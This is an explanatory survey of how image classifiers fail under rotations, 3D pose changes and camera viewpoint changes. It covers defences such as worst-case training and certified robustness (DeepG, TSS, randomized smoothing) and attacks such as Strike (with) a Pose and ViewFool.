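Voting combined with worst-of-ten training brought grid accuracy on ImageNet to 56.45%. The combination reached 81.52% on CIFAR-10 and 98.47% on digits when the group also widened the range of transformations in training to 40 degrees. An ImageNet classifier with both defences still fails on almost a quarter of the pictures it labels correctly when they are level.

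### A penalty for changing the answer

None of these methods directly rewards a classifier for giving the same answer to a picture and its rotated copy. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a term to the training loss that does:

loss + λ · Σ p′ ln(p′/p)

Here p is the probability that the classifier assigns to a label for the original picture, p′ is the probability it assigns to the same label for the transformed one, and the sum runs over all labels. The sum is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. For the turtle whose "turtle" and "rifle" scores swap, it is about 1.46. The sum is also zero when the two sets are identical but wrong, so the formula still needs the ordinary loss. λ sets how much agreement counts.

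On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to worst-of-ten training raised accuracy under grid search from 71.17% to 77.47%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the penalty raised it from 90.35% to 92.71%. Random training with the penalty and a single draw per picture reached 73.50% on CIFAR-10, which was better than worst-of-ten training without the penalty, and it was much quicker. A network designed to treat quarter turns alike reached 71.64% after random training. Yang's team chose λ by its grid accuracy on the test pictures, which inflates the results a little, although a wide range of values beat training without the penalty.

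They also proved that a model can resist rotation without losing clean accuracy. The proof assumes unlimited data, a family of models that includes every function unaffected by the transformations, and labels that don't depend on the angle. The last assumption holds for a house number tilted by 30 degrees but not for a 6 turned upside down. With real, limited data, the result held only in part. The penalty raised clean accuracy on house numbers slightly, from 96.03% to 96.13%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 91.76% to 90.41%.

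### Does resisting rotation weaken resistance to noise?

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) argue in *You can't have it all* that making a classifier more resistant to rotation makes it less resistant to pixel noise, and vice versa. They support this partly with a theorem about artificial data. Each "picture" is a row of d + 1 numbers with a label y, which is 1 or −1. The first number equals the label with probability p, which is at least a half. Each of the others follows a bell curve with mean 2cy/√d and standard deviation 1, where c is 1 or −1 according to a fixed pattern. Any one of these d numbers gives almost no information about the label, but all d together identify it about 97% of the time. A rotation moves the d numbers round in a circle by a multiple of m places and leaves the first number where it is, as a quarter turn leaves the centre of a picture in place.

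Noise of 4/√d per number is enough to give every one of the d numbers the mean that belongs to the other label. If a classifier is right with probability at least 1 − η under any such noise, the theorem limits its accuracy under random rotation to at most

1 − (m/d) · (1 − ηp/(1 − p))

As η approaches 0 and p approaches 1/2, the limit falls to 1 − m/d. For half turns, where m = d/2, the limit is 1/2, the same as guessing by coin toss.

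No classifier can reach that extreme case, though. The noise can disguise everything except the first number, so accuracy under noise can't exceed p, and η can't be smaller than 1 − p. When p is near a half, η is at least about a half. Also, a classifier that uses only the first number is right with probability p under both noise and rotation, so if p is 95%, it does well on both. The theorem therefore supports the paper's title only weakly.

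The experiments are better evidence. Noise of at most 2 on the 255-point pixel scale changed more than half the labels of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on rotations of up to 180 degrees, and changed fewer labels of one trained on rotations of up to 60 degrees. Conversely, training against stronger noise lowered the share of labels that stayed the same under random rotation. Kamath's group found the same pattern on digits, on a 100-class version of CIFAR and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They chose rotations at random rather than searching for ones that would change the label, and they mostly counted unchanged labels, not correct ones.

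The results from Engstrom and colleagues fit less neatly with a trade-off between resisting noise and resisting rotation. Training against noise lowered their CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on randomly rotated and shifted pictures by under three points, much less than it lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures. Training for both at once is possible, but Rowe and colleagues found that their best joint method did worse than specialised classifiers in every setting except the one that combined noise with rotation and shift. The trade-off seems real for the networks and training methods of those years, but none of these studies has shown that it is unavoidable.

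### What a certificate proves

When Yang's team enlarged their grid search from 775 to 7,500 versions of each image, accuracy fell only slightly, but even the finer grid leaves gaps between the angles it tries.

A certificate is a proof that no transformation in a stated range changes the classifier's label for a given picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on true worst-case accuracy, because the proof can fail even when no misleading angle exists. A grid search gives an upper bound, because it can miss misleading angles between the ones it tests.

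For shifts by whole pixels the proof is easy, because their number is finite and a program can try them all. Rotation angles are continuous, and interpolation makes them awkward. Each pixel of the rotated picture comes from a point in the original that usually lies between four pixels, and the nearer ones count for more in the blend. If the point lies a quarter of the way across and halfway down between pixels with values 0 and 100 above and 200 and 40 below, the result is

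0.375 × 0 + 0.125 × 100 + 0.375 × 200 + 0.125 × 40 = 92.5

As the angle changes, the source point travels along an arc. For a pixel 100 pixels from the centre, the arc from −30 to 30 degrees is about 105 pixels long and passes through more than a hundred groups of four pixels. A graph of the pixel's value against the angle is therefore a chain of short curves with a kink at every join. A colour photograph for an ImageNet classifier has 268,203 such graphs.

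The crudest bound takes the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the whole range of angles. Because it allows any combination of these values, it includes vast numbers of images that no rotation could produce, such as one with half its pixels taken from the image at −30 degrees and half from the image at 30 degrees. A proof based on this bound must cover those images too, so it usually fails.

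### How DeepG bounds a rotation

DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the fixed limits with sloping lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe its three steps:

1. For each pixel, DeepG computes the value at a sample of angles and fits a line that lies below all the sampled values and as close to them as possible. It fits another line above them.
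2. It calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the line and the true value can change as the angle changes.
3. It uses that limit to move the line far enough to be safe between the samples as well.

Suppose the gap between the lower line and the curve is 2 grey levels in the middle of a one-degree interval and can change by at most 10 levels per degree. At the ends of the interval, half a degree away, the gap could be as low as 2 − 10 × 0.5 = −3, so the line has to drop by 3 levels. If DeepG divides the interval into ten parts, the ends of each part are only 0.05 degrees from its midpoint. If the smallest gap at these midpoints is 0.2 levels, the gap elsewhere could be as low as 0.2 − 10 × 0.05 = −0.3, so the line has to drop by only 0.3 levels.

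Because the lines depend on the angle, all the pixels must at least roughly fit the same rotation, which excludes most of the impossible pictures. A second program, the verifier, carries the bounds through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the true label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the proof is complete. An attacker can also use the method. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to prove that a misleading picture stays misleading throughout a range of transformations.

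DeepG is slow, so Cohen's group, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, developed Super-DeepG, which replaces the repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can apply to all pixels at once. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, both versions certified 65% of pictures with a network whose clean accuracy was 74%. DeepG took about 40 minutes per picture and Super-DeepG 7.6 seconds, though DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, so part of the speedup comes from the hardware. The added speed also allows a finer division of the range, which improves precision. On digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 86% of pictures when it handled 6 degrees at a time. With 1 degree at a time, it certified 98%, which was every picture that the network classified correctly.

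### A proof from voting

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, sought proofs for networks too large for DeepG, and obtained them from voting. Their classifier draws many angles from a bell curve centred on zero, rotates the picture by each and returns the most frequent label. If the top label wins a share of at least p₁ and the runner-up at most p₂, no rotation smaller than the radius r can change the result:

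r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the angles, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a share p of the area to its left. If σ = 10 degrees, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −1.28, so r = 5 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 12.8 degrees.

The formula comes from the worst possible case, in which the network is right at every angle below 12.8 degrees and gives the runner-up at every angle above it. When the picture is level, 90% of the randomly drawn angles fall below this boundary. If someone first turns the picture 5 degrees towards the boundary, the bell curve of angles shifts by the same amount, and about 78% still fall below it. After a turn of 12.8 degrees, the two labels tie. Any other pattern of right and wrong answers with the same vote shares would tolerate at least as much rotation. A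 wider spread of angles increases the radius, but only if the network still gets the right answer on more strongly rotated copies.

In practice the program estimates the shares from a finite number of draws, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

### What interpolation costs

The formula assumes that turning a picture by 5 degrees and then by 7 gives the same result as turning it by 12. This isn't true on a grid of pixels, because the software blends the pixel values twice instead of once. Turning a picture by 5 degrees and back doesn't restore the original either. The 12.8 degrees therefore aren't guaranteed for a real picture without further work.

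Fischer's group treat the difference between the two results as pixel noise. They calculate a limit on its size and put a second vote inside the first, over copies with random noise, so that an error within that limit can't change the label. The error may exceed the limit with some small probability ρ, which they subtract from p₁ and add to p₂. With ρ = 0.05, the radius in the example shrinks from 12.8 to 10.4 degrees. The added noise also lowers p₁ by making the pictures harder to classify. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) found that rescaling CIFAR-10 pictures causes errors too large for this approach to handle with satisfactory accuracy, and notes that Fischer's group had the same problem with rotation.

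Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing), avoid rotating anything twice. For changes that combine exactly, such as blur, TSS votes over randomly changed copies, as in the idealised example. For rotation it doesn't vote over random angles:

1. It rotates the original once to each of many closely spaced angles.
2. At each angle it adds random pixel noise to up to 10,000 copies and takes a vote. The same formula, with σ now the spread of the noise, gives a radius measured in pixel values: how far the picture could change without changing the label.
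3. It calculates the largest possible difference in pixel values between any rotation in the range and the nearest of the chosen angles. If that is below the smallest radius, the label holds over the whole range.

For one CIFAR-10 setting, TSS used 556 angles, which could require 5.56 million runs of the network for one picture, although the program usually stops much sooner. It also computes 200 more rotations between neighbouring angles to tighten the bound in step 3, but these need no votes. TSS blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, so it doesn't matter how the corners are filled. This discards about a fifth of a square photograph.

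| Method | Pictures | Rotations covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-DeepG | Digits | up to 30° | 98% |
| TSS | Digits | up to 50° | 97.4% |
| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10 | up to 10° | 65% |
| TSS | CIFAR-10 | up to 10° | 70.6% |
| DeepG, as run by Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | up to 30° | 10.6% |
| TSS | CIFAR-10 | up to 30° | 63.6% |
| Super-DeepG | Tiny ImageNet | up to 5° | 18% |
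| TSS | ImageNet | up to 30° | 30.4% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. They cover different networks, and Cohen's team tested 100 pictures per network while Li's team tested 500. The TSS proofs hold with 99.9% confidence, whereas the DeepG proofs are certain. The Tiny ImageNet result, from April 2026, is for a network with no special training against rotation.

On CIFAR-10, the TSS classifier was also much harder to fool than an ordinary network. Under the strongest attacks Li's group tried within 30 degrees, its accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary network. On ImageNet, TSS provided a proof for 30.4% of the pictures but barely improved accuracy under attack, with 37.8% compared with 37.0%.

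### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies to one picture, and the usual kind starts from the unrotated original. In use, a camera may deliver a picture that is already tilted, and the original isn't available. Rotating a picture back doesn't restore it exactly, so a proof about the tilted picture doesn't show that the level one would have received the same label. Fischer's group offer a stronger certificate that bounds every original that could have produced the tilted picture, but it takes more computation and gives looser bounds.

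The proof also covers only the transformations written into it. When Li's group allowed a brightness change of up to 20% as well as rotation, certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 30.4% to 26.8%. The rotation in the proof is a software operation that blends pixels in a particular way. A camera tilted by 10 degrees records a new image instead of blending the pixels of an old one, so its picture may differ from every image the proof covers. The proof doesn't cover changes of viewpoint, which require a proof that starts from a 3D model.

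## A school bus turned on its side: unusual poses of 3D models

Rotating a photograph of a school bus never reveals its roof or underside. To test the Inception v3 classifier on such views, Alcorn, Li and colleagues moved and turned 3D models in front of a virtual camera in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018). Their 30 models match 30 ImageNet categories that might appear in traffic. Twenty are vehicles, and the others include a traffic light, a park bench and a German shepherd.

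### Six numbers for a pose

Each model is a mesh of triangles, about 9,900 on average, with a detailed colour pattern on its surface. A program called a renderer computes the picture a camera would take of the model under given lighting. Alcorn's group kept the mesh, pattern, background and camera fixed and changed only six numbers. Three move the object sideways (x), up or down (y), and towards or away from the camera (z). The other three are angles. Yaw turns a bus about its vertical axis, as when it drives round a corner, pitch raises or lowers its nose, and roll tips it onto its side.

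The program turns every corner of every triangle and then moves it:

new corner = R_yaw · R_pitch · R_roll · old corner + (x, y, z)

Each R is a 3 × 3 table of sines and cosines that performs one rotation, starting with the roll. A roll of 90 degrees moves a corner on the roof from 0.5 units directly above the centre of the bus to 0.5 units beside the centre and level with it. Adding (0, 0, −6) then moves the whole bus, including that corner, six units back. In the resulting picture, the bus lies on its side and looks smaller, because apparent width halves when distance doubles.

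The angles could take any value, and the object could be anywhere from about 2 to 30 units from the camera. Its centre had to stay inside the frame, but the rest of it could stick out. The background was plain grey, because classifiers can sometimes guess an object from its surroundings alone.

### Were the pictures fair?

Alcorn's group tested whether classifiers fail on such pictures simply because they look artificial. They stood each object upright at distances of 4, 6 and 8 units and turned it in yaw steps of 30 degrees, which gave 36 ordinary views per object. Inception v3 labelled 83.23% of these correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. Accuracy varied little with distance (84.2%, 84.4% and 81.1%).

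That score is high partly because the group had bought about 100 models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that Inception v3 recognised confidently. Still, the check makes it unlikely that poor rendering caused the failures on the same models in other poses. In a separate comparison of 56 real photographs with renderings in matching poses, Inception v3 gave the photograph and its rendering the same label 71% of the time.

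### A million random poses

The group then drew a million random poses for every object under each of three lighting settings. Over the three million pictures of each object, accuracy was 49.88% for the umbrella, 26.32% for the street sign, 3.48% for the school bus and 0.29% for the jeep. The median over the 30 objects was 3.09%. The mean was higher, about 7.1%, because a few objects were much easier than the rest.

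The wrong answers included 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Many were uncertain, with a typical probability of 0.21 compared with 0.41 for correct answers, so a program that ignored low-probability answers would avoid many of these errors. But even among answers with a probability of at least 0.7, the group found 797 different wrong labels.

Changing the light from bright to dark altered the accuracy for a typical object by at most 2.29 percentage points. That is large relative to the median accuracy of 3.09%, but under every lighting setting accuracy stayed far below the 83% for ordinary views.

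### Searching for a chosen mistake

So many poses fail that sampling poses at random is enough to find a mistake. Finding a pose that produces a particular wrong label, such as "snowplow" for the bus, is harder. Alcorn's group compared three search methods on this task, using each object's 50 most frequent wrong labels as targets.

The random search tests ten poses at each of 30 depths, then draws more poses between the two most promising depths. The other two searches start from the best of these poses and improve it in small steps, which requires knowing how the loss changes with each pose number. The loss is measured against the target label instead of the true one, so a lower loss is better.

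The finite-difference search estimates that change by rendering the object twice, with one pose number slightly raised and slightly lowered:

slope ≈ (L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)) / h

Here w is the pose number, L the loss and h a small step, which the group set at 0.001. Suppose the bus is at z = −6 and the classifier gives "snowplow" a probability of 13.5%, a loss of 2. The program renders the bus at −5.9995 and finds a loss of 1.9988, then at −6.0005 and finds 2.0012. The slope is (1.9988 − 2.0012)/0.001 = −2.4, so moving the bus closer lowers the loss. The program multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.001 and subtracts the result:

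new z = −6 − 0.001 × (−2.4) = −5.9976

That lowers the loss by only about 0.006. If the slope stayed the same, a hundred such steps would move the bus 0.24 units and raise the probability of "snowplow" to about 24%. In practice, the program adjusts all the pose numbers in each step. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree are treated as close together. The pose therefore has nine numbers, and each step takes 18 renderings. The method needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it works with query access.

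The third search uses a differentiable renderer, which blends colours gradually at the edges of triangles. In an ordinary renderer, a pixel at an edge switches abruptly from one colour to another, which gives no useful gradient. The gradual blend lets the program work backwards through the network and the renderer to compute how the loss changes with the pose.

| Search | Trials that reached the target label | Typical highest probability of the target |
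|---|---|---|
| Random | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The differentiable renderer did worst because its gradients were noisy, though its lighting and picture quality also differed slightly from the other renderer's. Each search ran for 100 rounds, which favours finite differences because that method uses 18 renderings per round, while random search uses one. Finite differences worked well here, whereas Engstrom's group found that gradient ascent did less damage than ten random guesses when rotating flat images. Starting from the best of 300 random poses probably helped finite differences avoid poor local maxima.

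### How small a turn is enough

To measure sensitivity to pose, Alcorn's group took 100 random poses of each object, all of which Inception v3 had labelled correctly. They gave one of the six pose parameters 100 new random values while keeping the other five fixed, and recorded the smallest change that produced a wrong label.

| What changed | New values that gave a wrong label | Smallest change that did so |
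|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31 degrees |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02 degrees |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17 degrees |

All the figures are medians, measured from random starting poses that the classifier happened to get right. Many of those poses may already have been close to failing, so the figures don't mean that an upright bus becomes unrecognisable when it tilts by 8 degrees. But smaller turns than those found may also fool the classifier, because 100 draws over a full circle leave gaps, and the nearest draw is on average about 2 degrees from the starting angle.

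### Failures in real photographs

The group also collected 150 photographs from the web that Inception v3 misclassified, five for each object, and put the 3D models in the same poses. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, the classifier also misclassified 98.3% of the renderings. This agreement is weaker evidence of realistic renderings than it seems, because the classifier gets nearly every random pose wrong anyway. When the photograph looked ordinary, the classifier labelled about 45% of the renderings correctly.

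The photographs show that such failures happen with real objects, as do the group's own videos of a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella filmed from odd angles. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the group picked pictures that the classifier had got wrong.

Classifiers probably fail here because people rarely photograph objects in such poses. For a sample of the failing poses, the group searched all of the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training pictures in the object's category and found none that looked similar.

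### Training on the failing poses

If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on unusual poses should help. Alcorn's group tried this with AlexNet, adding a category to ImageNet for each of the 30 objects. Each added category held 1,300 training pictures of the object in poses that Inception v3 had confidently misclassified. When scoring the retrained network, they accepted either the object's ordinary label or its new one as correct.

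On random poses of the 30 training objects, the median error fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same categories, such as a different model of the same vehicle type, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned to recognise the training objects themselves.

The test was weak because each category had only one 3D model, so the network couldn't learn how buses vary, for example. The network could also use the grey background to separate the new categories from ordinary photographs, and then tell the 30 objects apart by colour. The group suspected that many more models would help but had no large collection of high enough quality.

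Later work supports that only in part. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell 50 aircraft models apart, showing them some aircraft from every side and the others in a narrow range of orientations. When the number of aircraft shown from every side increased from 10 to 40, the networks got better at recognising the others in new orientations, but only in orientations that amount to rotating a familiar view in the plane of the picture. A network shown one aircraft only from above can learn to recognise it from above however the picture is rotated, but not from the side.

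Covering every pose in training doesn't remove the failures either. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) describes networks trained on pictures of 3D models, with camera and light positions drawn evenly from a fixed range. The networks still failed at many camera positions when tested on new pictures generated the same way.

### What the 97% measures

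Adobe Research's public account of the work, *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, reports that the network misclassified objects "in 97 percent of their poses overall". This figure is 100% minus the median accuracy of 3.09%. It measures how much of the space of poses the classifier gets wrong, and it is easy to mistake for the error rate in use.

Ordinary poses are rare when poses are drawn uniformly. Suppose a vehicle counts as upright if its pitch and roll are both within 20 degrees of level. The chance of drawing such angles is (40/360)², or 1.2%. It doubles to 2.5% because half a turn in both pitch and roll also leaves the vehicle upright, facing the other way. Distances of 4 to 8 units, as in the fairness check, make up 4 of the 28 units of depth, or 14%. Only about 0.35% of the random poses meet both conditions. A classifier that got all of these right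 and all the others wrong would score 0.35%, well below Inception v3's score.

Nearly four-fifths of the random poses put the object more than 8 units from the camera. A bus that just fills the 299-pixel-wide frame at 6 units is about 60 pixels wide at 30 units. Inception v3's correct answers clustered among poses close to the camera. In the simulation by Athalye's group, where the distance hardly varied, it correctly classified 68.8% of randomly turned models. The objects differed, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large suggests the choice of distances matters a great deal.

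But distance alone can't explain the errors. Alcorn's group repeated the random search with three footballs, and the classifier was wrong on only 4% or 5% of the pictures. A football has a distinctive pattern and looks much the same from every side, so the classifier could still recognise it far away. The group also tested 15 vehicles near the camera in the middle of the frame, varying only pitch and roll. In 83% of the sampled poses, the classifier got all 15 wrong.

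People would also fail to recognise the object in some of the random poses, so those poses wouldn't count as adversarial. A jeep seen from directly below could be almost any car. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) distinguishes uncommon viewpoints from "accidental" ones, which hide an object's structure, as when a painting is edge-on to the camera. More training could help with an uncommon view, but an accidental one may not contain enough information to identify the object. Alcorn's group didn't measure what share of their random poses people could recognise.

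A road camera records buses from every yaw angle, but almost always upright. If one picture in a hundred showed a random pose and the rest were ordinary views, the expected accuracy would be 0.99 × 83.2% + 0.01 × 7.1%, or 82.4%. With one in ten, it would be 75.6%. Overturned vehicles are so rare on roads that missing nearly all of them would hardly affect overall accuracy, but a miss could still endanger a driver approaching one. A drone or a robot sorting a pile of objects would encounter unusual poses much more often.

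### Newer networks and vision-language models

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, reused Alcorn's rendering method with a narrower range of poses. They centred each of 17 objects in the picture at a recognisable size, usually on a fitting background, and rotated it about one axis at a time. All 38 networks they tested were less accurate on rotated objects than on upright ones, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points. Accuracy was lowest at rotations of about 90 degrees.

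ResNet-50, a network of about the same age and accuracy as Inception v3, had labelled 93% of the upright pictures correctly. Since no network lost more than 45.5 points, ResNet-50 must have labelled at least 47% of the turned ones correctly. Abbas and Deny had chosen objects that ResNet-50 recognised well when upright, but the range of poses probably explains much of the difference from Inception v3's 3%.

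Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which learned from 300 million images, lost the least accuracy, 14.5 points. When Abbas and Deny rotated the objects about all three axes and also shrank them, its accuracy was 75%. For most networks, they could predict accuracy under the combined changes by multiplying the accuracies under each change alone. For example, a network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 90% of shrunken ones should be right on about 72% of objects that are both. These losses build up quickly when a test varies six pose parameters at once.

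The researchers also tested the networks on frames from videos filmed by people walking around real objects, such as benches and bicycles. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary web photographs of the same categories, and four networks did nearly as well on both. This test is closer to everyday use, but the videos rarely show objects in unusual poses, such as upside down.

Some vision-language models do much better. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested models on images of 3D objects without a background. The models had to choose between two names for each object, so guessing would score 50%.

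| Model | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Nearly half of the unusual poses had already fooled an EfficientNet, so the test was harder than one with randomly chosen poses. But it was much easier than picking one label from 1,000, because there were only two names to choose from. Still, Gemini scored within about two points of people, so an unusual pose doesn't always make a model fail. Ollikka's group couldn't tell whether Gemini did well because of how it processes pictures or because of what it was trained on.

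All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. A more recent test, *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), measures how well vision-language models judge rotation. Nine open models averaged 84.2% accuracy at telling whether an object had turned, but only 37.1% at judging the turn against a threshold of 90 degrees, where guessing would score 33.3% and people scored 93.3%. The test doesn't measure recognition, so a model that does poorly on it may still be able to name an overturned bus.

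## Finding the camera positions from which a classifier fails

The pose experiments in the last section needed a detailed 3D model of each object, and most real objects don't have one. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses about 100 pictures of the object. One program learns from these pictures how to draw the object from new camera positions, and a second program searches for positions from which a classifier mislabels the object.

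### How photographs become a 3D object

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a neural network that stores a single object or scene. It takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and outputs a colour and a density. The density is close to zero in empty air and high inside a solid. The colour can depend on the viewing direction because a shiny surface looks different from different sides.

To draw one pixel, the program follows a straight line from the camera through that pixel and runs the network at many points along it. The pixel's colour is

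C = Σ Tᵢ · αᵢ · cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the colour at point i. The short stretch of line that starts there has opacity αᵢ = 1 − exp(−τᵢδᵢ), where τᵢ is its density and δᵢ its length. Tᵢ is the share of the stretch's light that gets through all the stretches in front of it. Suppose a line crosses empty air, then a stretch with opacity 0.8 and brightness 200, then one with opacity 0.9 and brightness 50. The air adds nothing, the second stretch adds 0.8 × 200 = 160, and the third adds 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9, because only a fifth of its light gets past the second. The pixel's brightness is therefore 160 + 9 = 169.

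During training, the program draws the pixels of the original photographs, compares them with the true values and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared differences. This requires the camera's position for each photograph, which other software can estimate from the photographs themselves. If the network puts a chair leg too far back, the leg may still match one photograph, but it won't match photographs taken from the side. To match a hundred photographs from different positions, the network has to get the shape roughly right.

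### Searching for a region instead of a point

Three angles and three shifts of the camera describe the viewpoint. One angle can take any value, and the other two cover ranges of 60 and 140 degrees. The camera starts 4 units from the object and can shift by up to 1 unit along one axis and half a unit along the other two. Dong's group set these limits so that people could still recognise the object. They are much narrower than the limits in Alcorn's experiments, where an object could be 30 units away.

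The program doesn't look for a single bad viewpoint. It looks for a probability distribution p over viewpoints that makes this sum as large as possible:

average over v drawn from p of L(v) + λ · H(p)

L(v) is the classifier's loss on the image rendered from viewpoint v, and H(p) is the entropy of p, which rises as the distribution spreads out. Without the entropy term, the best choice would be the single viewpoint with the highest loss, because an average can't exceed the maximum. λ is the weight of the entropy term, and the group mostly used 0.01. Doubling the spread of one of the six numbers raises the entropy by about ln 2, or 0.69, which adds only 0.007 to the sum. The distribution therefore widens only where doing so barely lowers the average loss.

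It matters that the range of failing viewpoints is wide, because nobody can position a real camera exactly. If the classifier fails at one viewpoint but recovers two degrees away, a photographer will probably miss the failure. The NeRF's pictures also differ slightly from the real object, and those differences might mislead the classifier at a single viewpoint but are unlikely to do so over a whole range.

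In the group's tests on ResNet-50, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased the standard deviation of the angle with no limits from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees. The error rate over the whole distribution fell from 92.01% to 88.79%, because the wider distribution includes some viewpoints at which the classifier is right. The error rate at the centre of the distribution rose slightly, from 96% to 98%. The group then imitated careless camera placement by randomly moving the viewpoint by up to 10% of each allowed range, which is 36 degrees either way for the unlimited angle, and found that the broader distributions were more robust to these shifts.

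### Estimating gradients from samples

For each viewpoint number, the program draws a value u from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then applies the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and scales the result to fit the limits. For the angle that runs from 20 to 160 degrees, the program computes 90 + 70 · tanh(u), so a u of 1 gives 143 degrees and a u of 3 gives just under 160.

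To improve μ and σ, the program needs the gradient, which describes how the loss changes with them. Computing it exactly by working backwards through the classifier and the NeRF is possible in principle but takes a lot of memory. A picture of 400 by 400 pixels with 128 points per line requires 20 million runs of the small network, and the program would have to keep the intermediate results of all of them in memory at once. Dong's group put the requirement at more than 300 gigabytes.

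They estimate the gradient from samples instead. At each step the program draws 50 viewpoints, computes a picture and its loss for each, and moves μ in the direction

average of [ L · σε − 2λ · tanh(μ + σε) ]

where ε is the number of standard deviations between the draw and the centre. Take just two draws with σ = 0.2, one at ε = 1 with a loss of 3 and one at ε = −1 with a loss of 1. The first part averages (3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.2)/2 = 0.2, so the centre moves towards the viewpoint with the higher loss. The second part comes from the entropy and pushes the centre away from the limits, where tanh would squash the distribution. A similar formula widens the bell curve if the loss tends to be higher for draws far from the centre.

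After 100 steps, the program has drawn 5,000 pictures of the object. The method needs only query access to the classifier, but it was slow. On one graphics card, each object took about 6.5 hours for the NeRF and another 4.5 hours for the search.

### Results on 100 synthetic objects

The main test used 100 computer models of rigid objects, such as cars, chairs and hot dogs. The group trained a NeRF on 100 pictures of each, then attacked ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. ResNet-50 misclassified about 19% of the pictures used to train the NeRFs, and ViT-B/16 misclassified about 21%.

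| Share of pictures labelled wrongly | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random viewpoints within the limits | 53.98% | 47.52% |
| Viewpoints drawn from the found distribution | 88.79% | 82.14% |
| Centre of the distribution, drawn by the NeRF | 98% | 92% |
| Centre of the distribution, "real" image | 91% | 88% |

The word "real" in the last row is misleading. It appears to mean a picture made from the original 3D model instead of from the NeRF, since these objects exist only on a computer and couldn't have been photographed. This reading fits an appendix in which Dong's group explain that they couldn't obtain such images for objects filmed on video because they had no original 3D models. The 91% therefore shows that most of the failures don't depend on flaws in the NeRF, but it doesn't show whether the classifier would also fail on photographs.

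That row also gives the best evidence for the entropy term. Without the term, ViT-B/16 was wrong on 91% of the NeRF's pictures but only 77% of those from the original models, so some of the errors came from the NeRF's flaws. With it, the error rates were 92% and 88%. The group ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few objects may be due to chance.

The comparison with random viewpoints overstates the need for the search. The 53.98% is an average over 100 random viewpoints per object, whereas the 98% is for one carefully chosen viewpoint. If a classifier fails at just 5% of an object's viewpoints, 100 random draws will find at least one failure 99.4% of the time. Picking the worst of the 100 random viewpoints would therefore probably have fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every object too. The search's advantage is that it finds a whole region in which the classifier nearly always fails,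 so a photographer doesn't have to match an exact viewpoint.

Turning the camera caused more errors than shifts did. ResNet-50 was wrong at 96% of the centres when the program could change only the angles, and at 67% when it could change only the shifts (46% on pictures from the original models). With no shifts and every angle limited to a quarter of its range, the error rate at the centre was still 79%. It was 85% when the program could make only changes that also apply to a flat photograph (tilt, shift and scale), though the camera angle that stayed fixed in that test may already have been difficult for the classifier.

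### Results on physical objects

For the physical tests, the group photographed eight objects on white paper with a handheld phone, about 100 times each. They trained the NeRFs, found the viewpoints that mislead ResNet-50, filmed a short video around each viewpoint and took 100 frames from it. The classifier mislabelled every frame of the school bus, the keyboard, the shoe and one of two warplanes. It mislabelled 99 frames of a French loaf, 95 of a pineapple and 81 of the other warplane. It labelled all 100 frames of an orange correctly, probably because an orange looks much the same from every side.

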